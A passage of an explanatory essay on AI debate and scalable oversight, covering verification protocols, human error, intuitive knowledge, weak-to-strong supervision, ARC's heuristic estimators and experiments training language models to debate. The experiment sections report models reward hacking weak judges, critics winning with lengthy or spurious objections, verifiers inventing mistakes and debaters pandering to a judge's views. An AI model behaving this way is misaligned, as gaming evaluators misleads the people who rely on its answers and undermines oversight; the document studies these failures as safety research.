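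But suppose the program has to find each town's website and then search it for meeting minutes. The later queries now depend on earlier answers, and Alice might switch between slightly different versions of those answers as it suits her. To prevent this, she first sends a checksum for each level of queries. At most one record close to the correct one fits a given checksum, so she has to stick to a single version. The two then check the last level first and work back to the initial queries, which depend only on the original question.

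This takes the checker more work because part of that work grows with εℓ, the number of errors the computation tolerates. With ℓ = 1,000,000 look-ups and ε = 0.001, both εℓ and 1/ε are 1,000.

### Oracles that are low-degree polynomials

The other condition concerns the oracle. Suppose some polynomial of fairly low degree, over a large finite field, gives the oracle's answer to every question. Suppose also that people can query it at any point of the field, including points that don't correspond to a real question. A single query is then enough to check the whole computation, however fragile it is:

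1. Alice runs the program. She finds a polynomial G whose value at i is the program's i-th query, and a polynomial F whose value at every point z is the oracle's answer to G(z). She commits to both.
2. She proves, again with Kilian's protocol, that the program outputs "yes" when its i-th query is G(i) and the answer is F(i).
3. The checker picks a random point u, and Alice reveals G(u) and F(u), with a proof that they match her commitments.
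4. The checker asks the oracle about G(u) and accepts if the answer is F(u).

For example, suppose an oracle squares numbers and a program asks it about 2 and then 3. Then G(z) = z + 1, and F(z) should be (z + 1)². Alice lies only about the second answer, claiming it is 10 instead of 9, so she uses F(z) = 6z − 2, which gives 4 and 10. If the checker picks u = 7, Alice reveals G(7) = 8 and F(7) = 40, and the checker catches the lie because the oracle's answer to 8 is 64. Her false polynomial agrees with the true one only at z = 1 and z = 3, so if the checker picks u at random from the integers modulo 101, she avoids detection with probability 2/101.

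The theorem assumes that a lattice problem called SIS is hard, and like the hash-tree protocol, it only covers a dishonest Alice limited to polynomial time. The table below gives the resources required, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In it, n is the length of the input, D is the depth of the circuit that describes the program, and d is the number of levels of queries. The chance of error in the first two rows is at most 2^(−σ).

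| Condition | Dishonest Alice | Checker's queries | Checker's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, queries independent of earlier answers | unlimited | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust, d levels of queries | unlimited | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, any queries | polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial time | 1 | n | logarithmic |

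Chen and colleagues suggest applying the last protocol to databases such as the web, because a standard construction extends any database to a low-degree polynomial. A snapshot of about a trillion bits becomes a polynomial of degree 40 in 40 variables. For 1,000 look-ups, F has degree 40,000, and a false F would pass with probability around 10^(−34) in a field with 2^128 elements.

The query in step 4 is the difficulty, because the value of the extended polynomial at a random point is a weighted sum of all trillion bits, which nobody can find by visiting a website. A trusted operator would have to store the snapshot and compute such sums on request. Alice would need up to 40,000 of these sums to construct F.

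### How robust computations compare with stable arguments

Random spot checks are a special case of Bob's weighted choice in which each of the ℓ answers has weight 1/(εℓ), so the weights add up to 1/ε. Any set of errors that changes the output of an ε-robust computation contains more than εℓ answers, so its total weight is above 1. Li and colleagues point out that ε-robustness therefore limits fractional block sensitivity to about 1/ε, which is 10 for the council minutes.

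A computation can have low sensitivity without being robust to errors. Suppose a conclusion depends on one official ruling and on a majority of 999 other documents, 666 of which support it. The sensitivity is 1 + 666/167, or about 5. But a single error about the ruling can change the conclusion, so the computation isn't robust to even one wrong answer in 1,000.

The frameworks also differ in what the participants must specify in advance. Chen and colleagues assume an explicit program, which Alice runs in full. Li and colleagues specify only the rule for combining subclaims, and Alice splits claims during the debate. In the three-level tree with 99 papers or pieces of evidence at each split, she writes out 297 subclaims, whereas a single prover would have to commit to all 970,299 leaves.

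The single-prover protocol and recursive debate each handle computations that the other cannot. In the single-prover protocol, only the oracle's answers have to be robust, because Alice uses Kilian's protocol to prove that she ran every ordinary step correctly. She can therefore prove that she correctly ran a regression with a million steps, even if an error in any one of them would ruin the result. If she defended the same program in a recursive debate by repeatedly halving it, the sensitivity would be about a million.

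### Would human judgement meet these conditions?

Human judgement is unlikely to be a low-degree polynomial that can be queried at any point, because nobody can assess a contract where x is 5. Chen and colleagues present the low-degree case as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. If a reward model replaced the human raters, neither condition would be necessary, because the network's weights are readable code and the classical methods would apply. However, those methods would prove only what the reward model outputs.

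Robustness is more plausible. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that because people make mistakes, a conclusion doesn't mean much if changing a few answers would overturn it. But its theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct, and the tolerance for errors has to cover people's mistakes as well as Alice's lies. If the council-minutes program tolerates 100 errors and people would misread 60 of the websites, Alice can tell only 40 lies before the result is unreliable. The checker then needs 50 look-ups instead of 20 for the same assurance.

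Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by taking the majority answer from several people, but they leave open how to formalize this. Redundancy reduces random human errors but does little against a prover who chooses where to lie. Suppose the answers to 1,000 questions must all be "yes". If one person answers each question, Alice can change the outcome with one lie among 1,000 answers, or 0.1%. If five people answer each question, she needs three lies among 5,000 answers, or 0.06%, so the computation is less robust by the theorem's measure. Repetition works much better when a conclusion depends on one question that many people can answer.

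Redundancy also fails if people make the same mistakes. If five people are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.9% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they are always wrong together, however many people answer. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* explains that checking people one at a time wouldn't reveal this. By its calculation, even a slight correlation can make billions of answers worth no more than 100 independent ones.

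In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) examined the similar assumption that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. He proposed a debate in which Bob may overrule the human answers to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob overrules. Irving was unsure what happens when their computing power is limited.

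He also warned that the fraction depends on which questions are counted. Trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that make up a tiny share of those people normally answer, and people might be wrong about most of them. A single prover is less able to do this, because a program that people fixed in advance determines the questions. But people can only fix a program for a task they know how to describe, and Chen and colleagues list other tasks as an open problem.

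In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known correct answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". This would show how much robustness developers can demand while the system still makes progress, but not how often people are wrong. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

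## Answers known only by experience or intuition

An experienced physicist may sense that conservation of energy will solve a problem more cleanly than adding up the forces. If asked how she knows, she can only say that she has solved a lot of problems. She can't give the kind of argument that every debate protocol so far needs, one that splits into parts a person can judge.

A translator may be in the same position. Suppose a language model has read a great deal of Klingon and English but has never seen a translation between them. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022) point out that neural networks can already translate between some languages with little or no parallel text. The researchers ask whether machine learning could eventually do the same for highly intelligent animals, where no bilingual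 speaker could check the result.

Suppose a model tells a judge who speaks no Klingon that "qapla" means "great success", and its opponent says it means "minor success". The debaters can quote sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is weak evidence. If each one favors "great" by odds of 1.05 to 1, then 200 independent sentences favor it by more than 17,000 to 1, but a judge who sees only one of them should be only 51% sure. Even using one sentence as evidence requires knowing what its other words mean, which may be as hard as the original question. The sentences also aren't independent, because one wrong guess about a common neighboring word affects many of them.

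### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things, reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, and learning from data and generalizing. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning. They had hoped it could also reach much of what a model learns from data, because a long argument in steps that people can follow might support the same conclusion.

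Their experience with the physics debates made them doubt this. They wrote that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson who checks every step. Experts need far fewer steps because they use concepts the layperson lacks, and they often trust those concepts because of past success rather than proof.

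This doesn't always defeat debate. According to Barnes and Christiano, the trouble arises when a model has learned concepts or instincts that let it answer a question quickly, but an opponent can build an obfuscated argument that those concepts don't help to take apart. In addition, one of these must hold:

- Every argument that people could follow is so long and unwieldy that the model itself couldn't necessarily find an error in it.
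- The model could find an error in such an argument if there were one, but it can't convince the judge of this.

The translator could in principle defend "great success" with 1,000 pages of statistics on how Klingon speakers use the word, but the argument would be unwieldy, and the translator's fluency would not help it find a page with a mistake. The physicist would notice a mistake in an energy argument at once, so the fact that she sees none is good evidence that the argument is right. But the judge can't use this evidence without knowing how good the physicist is at noticing mistakes, and a dishonest opponent will claim to be just as good.

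Barnes wanted a protocol that would recognize arguments whose flaws the debaters could quickly locate, and this would help the physicist. But in her comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she noted that models may still know things for which there is no argument that humans can understand. She also cited Christiano's example of translation without parallel text, where debaters may have no compact and stable argument.

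AI systems might have fewer unexplained intuitions than people do. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may forget their reasons because remembering them has rarely been useful. Debate rewards a model for explaining itself, so training might produce a model that keeps track of its reasons. But keeping track takes resources, and a great deal of them when the reason for an answer is a whole training set.

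### A debater who knows only the top answer

Even if the translator is always right about what "qapla" means, it doesn't have the solvable decomposition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues require, so the half of Theorem 6.1 that guarantees a reward for a true answer doesn't apply. A small example shows how the reward disappears.

In the review of five studies at five hospitals each, the drug helped patients at 17 of the 25 hospitals. When Alice knew every result, Bob lost 0.25 by lying and 0.125 by agreeing with her. Suppose instead that she can tell from long experience that the drug works, but doesn't know which studies or hospitals found a benefit. Bob says that the drug doesn't work. To stay consistent, he says that two studies found a benefit at all five hospitals and the other three found one at only two hospitals each, but that he doesn't know which studies are which. His answers imply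 that each hospital had a 64% chance of finding a benefit, while the true share is 68%. Alice can only pick a hospital at random and say that 64% is too low, which earns her 0.04 on average. Bob therefore does better by lying than by agreeing with her.

She is no better off under the protocol of Li and colleagues, in which she has to answer every subclaim. This protocol favors a well-informed liar over an honest debater with sound intuition. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and Alice can tell that about 66 do but not which ones. If she marks 66 at random, about 22 of those marks will be wrong, and she will lose a third of single-level debates. A dishonest Alice who knows which 49 papers support the assumption, but claims that 66 do, will lose only 26% of the time.

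In full-transcript debate, Alice has no reasoning to write down when she knows an answer only by experience or intuition. None of these protocols makes people accept a false answer because of her ignorance, but training on such debates pushes her toward answers she can defend, even on questions where her instinct was better.

### Is a readable argument only polynomially longer?

The extended Church–Turing thesis seemed to imply that people could follow any computation with a polynomial slowdown. This could mean two different things for the translator.

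Anyone with a calculator could check a step of the network's arithmetic, because each step multiplies or adds two numbers. A full record would contain no more steps than the network itself performs. A debate about this record would work, but it would establish only that the network outputs "great success" when it is given "qapla", not that the word means "great success".

To show that, the debaters need the evidence, which is in the network's training text. The thesis doesn't limit the length of that evidence, because it compares two ways of running the same computation on the same input, and the training text isn't part of the input when the finished network translates a sentence. The network might translate the sentence in one second, but if it learned from ten trillion words, debaters who read a million words a second would need almost four months to read that text.

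Barnes pointed out to Filan that a reasonably efficient model will store a rule it learned from its training data, but not how well the rule did on each part of that data. This keeps the debaters from using recursion to check the rule. Alice would have to state how well her rule worked on each half of the data, and Bob would have to pick the half where she exaggerated, repeating this about 43 times until a single word was left. Without a record of the results, Alice can't state the figures honestly and Bob can't tell which half to pick.

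Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, draw a different conclusion from the same thesis, that an efficient computer program can simulate anything physical. If so, an AI system's advantage over people is unlikely to come mainly from computing power, and more likely comes from facts about the world that it has learned and people haven't. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve problems that are NP-hard in general, probably because it has learned something about the particular cases that occur in nature. If they are right, a very capable system will normally get its answers from experience, and a theory that measures debaters only by their computing power leaves out the main source of that system's advantage.

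They also object that most theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will rule. In their model, the debaters have to learn this one verdict at a time and never see the correct answers. For some problems of this kind, debaters learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but can never learn them if they compete.

### A record of 1,000 cases

Alice could cite her track record instead of arguing about the problem itself. She could say that she has a hunch, and that her hunches were right in 970 of the last 1,000 problems.

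Debate can check this claim. The answers to the old problems are in the back of the book, so a judge who knows no physics can settle any entry by looking it up. Suppose people will trust Alice if at least 900 entries are right. Her record falls short only if at least 71 of the 970 successes she lists are false. The sensitivity is 970/71, or about 14, so Bob can pick entries at random and expose such a record in at least one debate in 14.

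If the record is genuine and the new problem is like a random draw from the old ones, Alice has roughly a 97% chance of being right. The second condition is the weaker assumption. Suppose 900 of the old problems had no friction and she got 891 of them right, while 100 had friction and she got 79 right. If the new problem has friction, the relevant figure is 79%, and with only 100 cases, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 86%. If the new problem is about quantum physics, she has no relevant record.

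Alice will want to count all 1,000 cases, and Bob will want to count only those that resemble the new one. Someone then has to decide which similarities matter. Friction matters and the color of the streetcar doesn't, but knowing this takes experience in physics, which the judge lacks. A debater who is free to choose which cases count can usually find a set that supports their side.

If a tenth of future problems are of a type that never appeared in the record, and Alice gets all of those wrong, her error rate rises from 3% to 12.7%. A perfect record would not rule out failures on new types of problem, or rare failures on familiar ones. A system that gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of handling 1,000 cases without giving one.

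The translator can't make this argument, because nobody has ever compared its translations with correct ones. It has an enormous record of predicting the next word in Klingon texts, but predicting Klingon and explaining it in English are different tasks. A model could be superb at prediction and still produce English translations that please readers rather than accurate ones.

### Letting a strong model learn from a weak teacher

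Developers could trust the way a model generalizes instead of relying on arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one of many papers to mention this approach, defines weak-to-strong supervision as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for a person, to test whether the strong model outperforms it after training.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023. They measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong student the training recovers. For example, the weak model might get 60% of questions right, while the strong model would get 90% after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 80% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the gap. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and added a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own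 confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

Training a model on a small set of imperfect human examples suits knowledge that comes from experience. For example, a model may already be able to translate well, so a few hundred flawed translations by a beginner would be enough to show it what people want. The beginner's mistakes follow no pattern, so the easiest way for the model to fit most of the examples is to translate well.

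The approach is much less reassuring when the teacher's errors do follow a pattern. Suppose people label 1,000 physics problems and get 30 wrong, all because they misunderstand friction. A model that gives correct answers agrees with 970 of the labels. A model that predicts what people will say agrees with all 1,000, and training will favor it. Barnes told Filan that, in training generally, mistakes in the data give an advantage to a system that reasons about how to score well over one that simply describes the world. Researchers can see which kind of model they got in a weak-to-strong experiment, because they have the correct answers, but they can't with Klingon, where they don't have them.

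Wrong verdicts may do even more damage when a model learns from debates. In ordinary online learning, where a learner predicts labels one at a time and sees each label after predicting it, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but its mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k if the judge is wrong k times. If d is 20 and the judge errs 100 times, d × k is 2,000, which is 20 times the number of judge errors. This is a worst case, and a model learning from real debates might make fewer mistakes, but a low rate of human error does not by itself guarantee a low rate of model error.

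### Learning the prior

When several rules fit the data equally well, a network's architecture and training method determine which one it learns. This tendency is the network's prior, and nobody designed it to be sensible. In 2020 Christiano proposed replacing it with people's sense of what is plausible. He called the method learning the prior, and Barnes later called it imitative generalization.

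Barnes explained it to Filan with pictures of dogs. In a set of labeled photos, all the huskies happen to be standing on snow. People now want to label new photos, in which some huskies stand on grass. The people who will do the labeling know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. The method looks for a written guide, z, that would let them do the job:

1. People say how plausible a guide is, without checking whether it works. This gives Prior(z).
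2. They use the guide to label the old photos. For each photo x with the correct label y, this gives P(y | x, z), the probability that a person with the guide assigns to the correct label.
3. A search over many guides finds the one with the highest score.
4. People use the winning guide to label a random sample of the new photos, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest.

The score in step 3 is

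log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the old photos. People can't rate every guide and every photo, so networks learn to imitate their ratings as well. But each network only has to imitate people on material of the same kind as its training examples, and people can check its work by doing a random sample themselves. People, and not a network, make the leap from snow to grass.

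Suppose one guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another describes it as a dog in a picture with a lot of white at the bottom. Both fit the old photos. If people find the first guide 1,000 times as plausible, it wins by log 1,000, or about 6.9 points.

A small difference in fit can erase that lead. If people with the wolf guide give the correct label a probability of 99%, and people with the snow guide give it 99.9%, the snow guide gains about 9 points on the wolf guide over 1,000 photos and overtakes it. People's judgment of which guide is more plausible decides between them only when the guides fit the data almost equally well.

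For the physicist, the guide might include the rule that energy arguments usually work better than force arguments when there is no friction. The search tests this rule once against all the past problems, and debaters can then cite the guide instead of arguing about whose experience is better. For the translator, the guide would be something like a dictionary, a grammar and an encyclopedia of Klingon life. People would use different guides to predict the next word in Klingon texts, and would then judge translations using the one that helped them most while still seeming plausible.

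A guide containing everything that a large model knows about Klingon would be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that debaters could quote the relevant passages to the judge, but then the guide can contain hidden errors, like any other long argument. Searching for the best text is also much harder than training a network, because there is no simple way to calculate which small change to a text would improve it.

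Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People recognize a husky more easily from a few pictures than from a page of description, and it isn't clear what a guide to protein folding would contain. Barnes considered using a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, so that a person could rely on a "fluffy coat" detector without understanding how it works. People would have to judge whether the notes are accurate, and a note that calls a snow detector a husky detector would still fit the old photos, because the huskies in them appear in snow.

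People can also misjudge plausibility. Much of what science has discovered seemed absurd at first, so a method that marks down strange claims might underrate true ones such as quantum mechanics. Overcoming a strong prejudice takes a lot of data, and little is available for some claims.

Barnes told Filan she didn't think anyone had a version that would actually work, only impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing. She saw the central problem as finding something people can understand that is as easy to optimize as a large neural network. Christiano later suspected that a guide good enough to compete with a network would have to look a lot like the network's weights.

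### Explanations that nobody has to read

If the guide looks like a list of weights, people can't use it, but a computer program might be able to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is looking for explanations that a program could use. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it and estimate how the network behaves.

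Such an estimate rests on a heuristic argument, which is a calculation based on how a system works. The calculation may assume things nobody has proved, such as that two quantities are independent, and it can be corrected if someone points out a structure it left out. For example, many artificial neurons output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs instead would give 0.40, give or take about 0.06.

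For a whole network, ARC's method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, variance and more detailed statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, by proof and by experiment, that this can be substantially more efficient than sampling random inputs. The result covers wide multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they have no learned intuitions to explain. ARC conjectures that for every architecture, some estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks.

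ARC forbids its estimators to rely on track records. They may never assume that behavior they haven't examined resembles behavior they have. ARC illustrates the rule with the question of how many numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 do. A pollster would estimate 60%. An estimator that follows ARC's rule starts from a heuristic argument that the share should be about half and corrects only for the 100 numbers it has checked, so its estimate moves by about a millionth of a percentage point. If the heuristic argument is wrong, the estimate will stay wrong until somebody finds the structure that explains why.

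ARC makes an exception for facts about the outside world. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so counting is acceptable. Unlike the outside world, a model has been shaped by training to look good to people, and may have been shaped to fool them. By this reasoning, the translator may learn from a sample of Klingon how often "qapla" follows a battle, but people shouldn't conclude from a sample of good translations that the translator is honest.

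In the long run, ARC hopes to record each new structure in a network as it forms during training, and to use these records to estimate how often the finished network would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. Developers could then train the network to lower the estimate. The records matter because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a finished network were like that, studying its weights would reveal nothing more than its behavior does. The work of turning structure into something an estimator can use is still at an early stage, and ARC has no nontrivial example that it fully understands. Christiano, who returned to lead the organization in 2026, put its chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

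An estimator also needs a precise definition of what it should estimate. "The network's average output" is precise, but "the share of Klingon sentences that it translates correctly" isn't, unless someone can define a correct translation mathematically. One approach, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, avoids the need for such a definition by checking whether the model produced an answer in its usual way. If the model usually translates using what it has learned about Klingon, but produced "great success" by predicting what the judge wanted to hear, a detector could flag the difference without anyone knowing what "qapla" means. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet turned this approach into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it was mostly on hold.

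## Language models trained to debate: results by type of question

When Guan and Hou trained language models with prover-estimator debate, neither debater learned much. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover claimed that a particular answer was right. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as the judge. They checked the last subclaim several times and used the majority verdict.

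Both debaters began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Bob's weights changed every round and Alice's only every fifth, so she had at most 20 updates. Bob's training rewarded a low Brier score, the squared difference between the probability he gave and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If Bob always answered 50%, he would score 0.25 whatever the truth was.

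Bob's score fluctuated with no clear trend, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behavior at the end was almost the same as at the start. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Bob's estimates stayed near 50% at every level, even though he had access to the passage.

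Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimization, because gradual adjustments to a network's weights may not find the strategies that the theorem proves exist. They consider the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but their models were too small and their debates too shallow to establish that. Their abstract also describes agents that learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little Alice changed.

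The experiment met few of the theorem's conditions:

| The theorem assumes that | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Alice's splits are stable | Her subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| Alice can answer every subclaim | Nobody measured this, and she often couldn't write a coherent split |
| Bob responds well to Alice's strategy | His estimates didn't consistently improve |
| The judge is always right | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

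The game also differed in that Bob gave each subclaim a separate probability instead of giving one to every combination, so he couldn't say that exactly one of five was false. If he gives all five 80% and treats them as independent, he implies a 33% chance that they are all true, even when he is certain that one isn't. Guan and Hou don't regard their results as a refutation of the protocol. They planned to compare it with direct answers and ordinary recursive debate, but they report no accuracy figures for that comparison.

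### Questions about a text the judge cannot see

Many earlier experiments also used QuALITY, often with the passage hidden from the judge. Debaters can then easily help the judge by quoting the passage. If the question is who took a letter, the honest debater can quote the sentence in which the butler puts it in his pocket. That quotation is a witness, so the judge doesn't need to read the other 5,000 words.

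In an early study, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of debate between people didn't significantly help human judges. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and the judge's accuracy rose.

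Zachary Kenton and others then tried questions on which the debaters' only advantage over the judge was greater ability, including mathematics, programming and logic. They found smaller gains over consultancy, a baseline in which a single system argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage on QuALITY also weakens when the judge can see the passage. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. This is useful, but we can learn little from it about whether debate can check difficult reasoning.

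### Programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding any information. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a second copy of the model decided whether to agree with the solution. The two argued for two rounds, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the consultancy baseline, only the first model argued.

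The metric was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes wrong ones. It penalizes a judge that calls every solution correct. If 60% of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
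| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. They treat this as a hypothesis because five pairings can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that better models debate better.

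Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. A natural explanation, based on the theory, is that the claim "this program works" covers every input, so one failing input refutes it. A critic who thinks the program is correct has no equally short way to show it.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, as one would expect if the critic mainly contributes a counterexample. We can therefore learn little from these tasks about debates that must go many levels deep.

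### Facts and matters of opinion

Debaters have less to show the judge when the question is about a fact they learned in training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each copy defended one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and neither was told the correct answer.

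Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. This improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With consultancy, judges' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read one debate did better on a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this wasn't significant either.

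Results were less consistent when language models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance. Both models already answered most of the questions correctly without debate, so their accuracy had little room to improve.

When a question has no correct answer, the honest debater loses the advantage that debate depends on. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested subjective questions with judges assigned a personality, such as that of a vindictive person who favors vigilante justice. The debaters tended to choose the side that would suit the judge over the side they had favored beforehand. They were more persuasive when they argued for their earlier view, but their arguments against it were rated higher in quality.

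### Mathematics problems with a judge that makes mistakes

Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge reach a verdict. Training debaters on the verdicts is a harder test, because it rewards them for finding the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters this way on competition-style mathematics problems.

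Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution. Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticized it in at most 150 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct, voting eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress.

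Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last of these. More importantly, without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell after the peak while her reward kept rising, because she was learning to get high scores from the judge instead of solving the problems. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers need this stability on questions without an answer key, where they can't measure accuracy to see when to stop training.

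Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually end this way unless the rules restrain the players. A 150-word limit worked here, but some errors take more words than that to explain.

If Bob can beat correct solutions, the debate isn't complete in the theory's sense. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is tolerable in training because people will use only Alice's first answer. They want that answer to face the harshest possible criticism, and Bob doesn't need to be honest to provide it. Alice can still learn from debates she usually loses, as long as correct solutions lose less often than wrong ones. But people can't then use the debate to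 tell whether a particular answer is right.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which Alice's accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but Bob learned to sway the judge with spurious criticism and the judge's verdicts got worse. Wells and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, which may partly explain the different results.

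Another of their tests examined Bob's knowledge separately from his ability to explain it. Bob learned to judge solutions correctly when they rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Barnes and Christiano had worried about debaters who can recognize the truth but struggle to convince a judge of it.

The rules may have made Bob's job harder. In full-transcript debate, Alice loses if any of her steps is wrong. Here the judge ruled on the final answer, so a judge who accepted that step 4 was wrong still had to work out whether the answer was right.

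When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning, a rebuttal from Alice helped, though it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

It is less clear whether Bob has to learn at all. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoring the ones that did best with the judge. Across 28 programming, puzzle and Lean problems, adding a critic generally made Alice's chosen solutions more accurate, but favoring the critic's most effective critiques made no significant further difference.

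The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten or twenty attempts applies much weaker pressure than a full training run, and an untrained critic may be good enough until Alice learns how to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's debaters also couldn't reason privately, so critics sometimes announced several nonexistent errors before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

### Proofs and critics of critics

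Because random checks work badly on proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a critic that reads the whole proof. Their system has three roles:

1. A generator writes a proof.
2. A verifier lists the proof's problems and gives it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.
3. A meta-verifier checks whether those problems exist and justify the score.

The third role closes a loophole in the verifier's reward, which at first depended only on how close its score was to a human expert's. If a proof deserved 0 because step 7 divided by zero, a verifier that gave it 0 for an imaginary mistake in step 3 would still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a verifier receives nothing for an invented objection. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as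 before. The meta-verifier itself gave these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh assessment by mathematicians would be.

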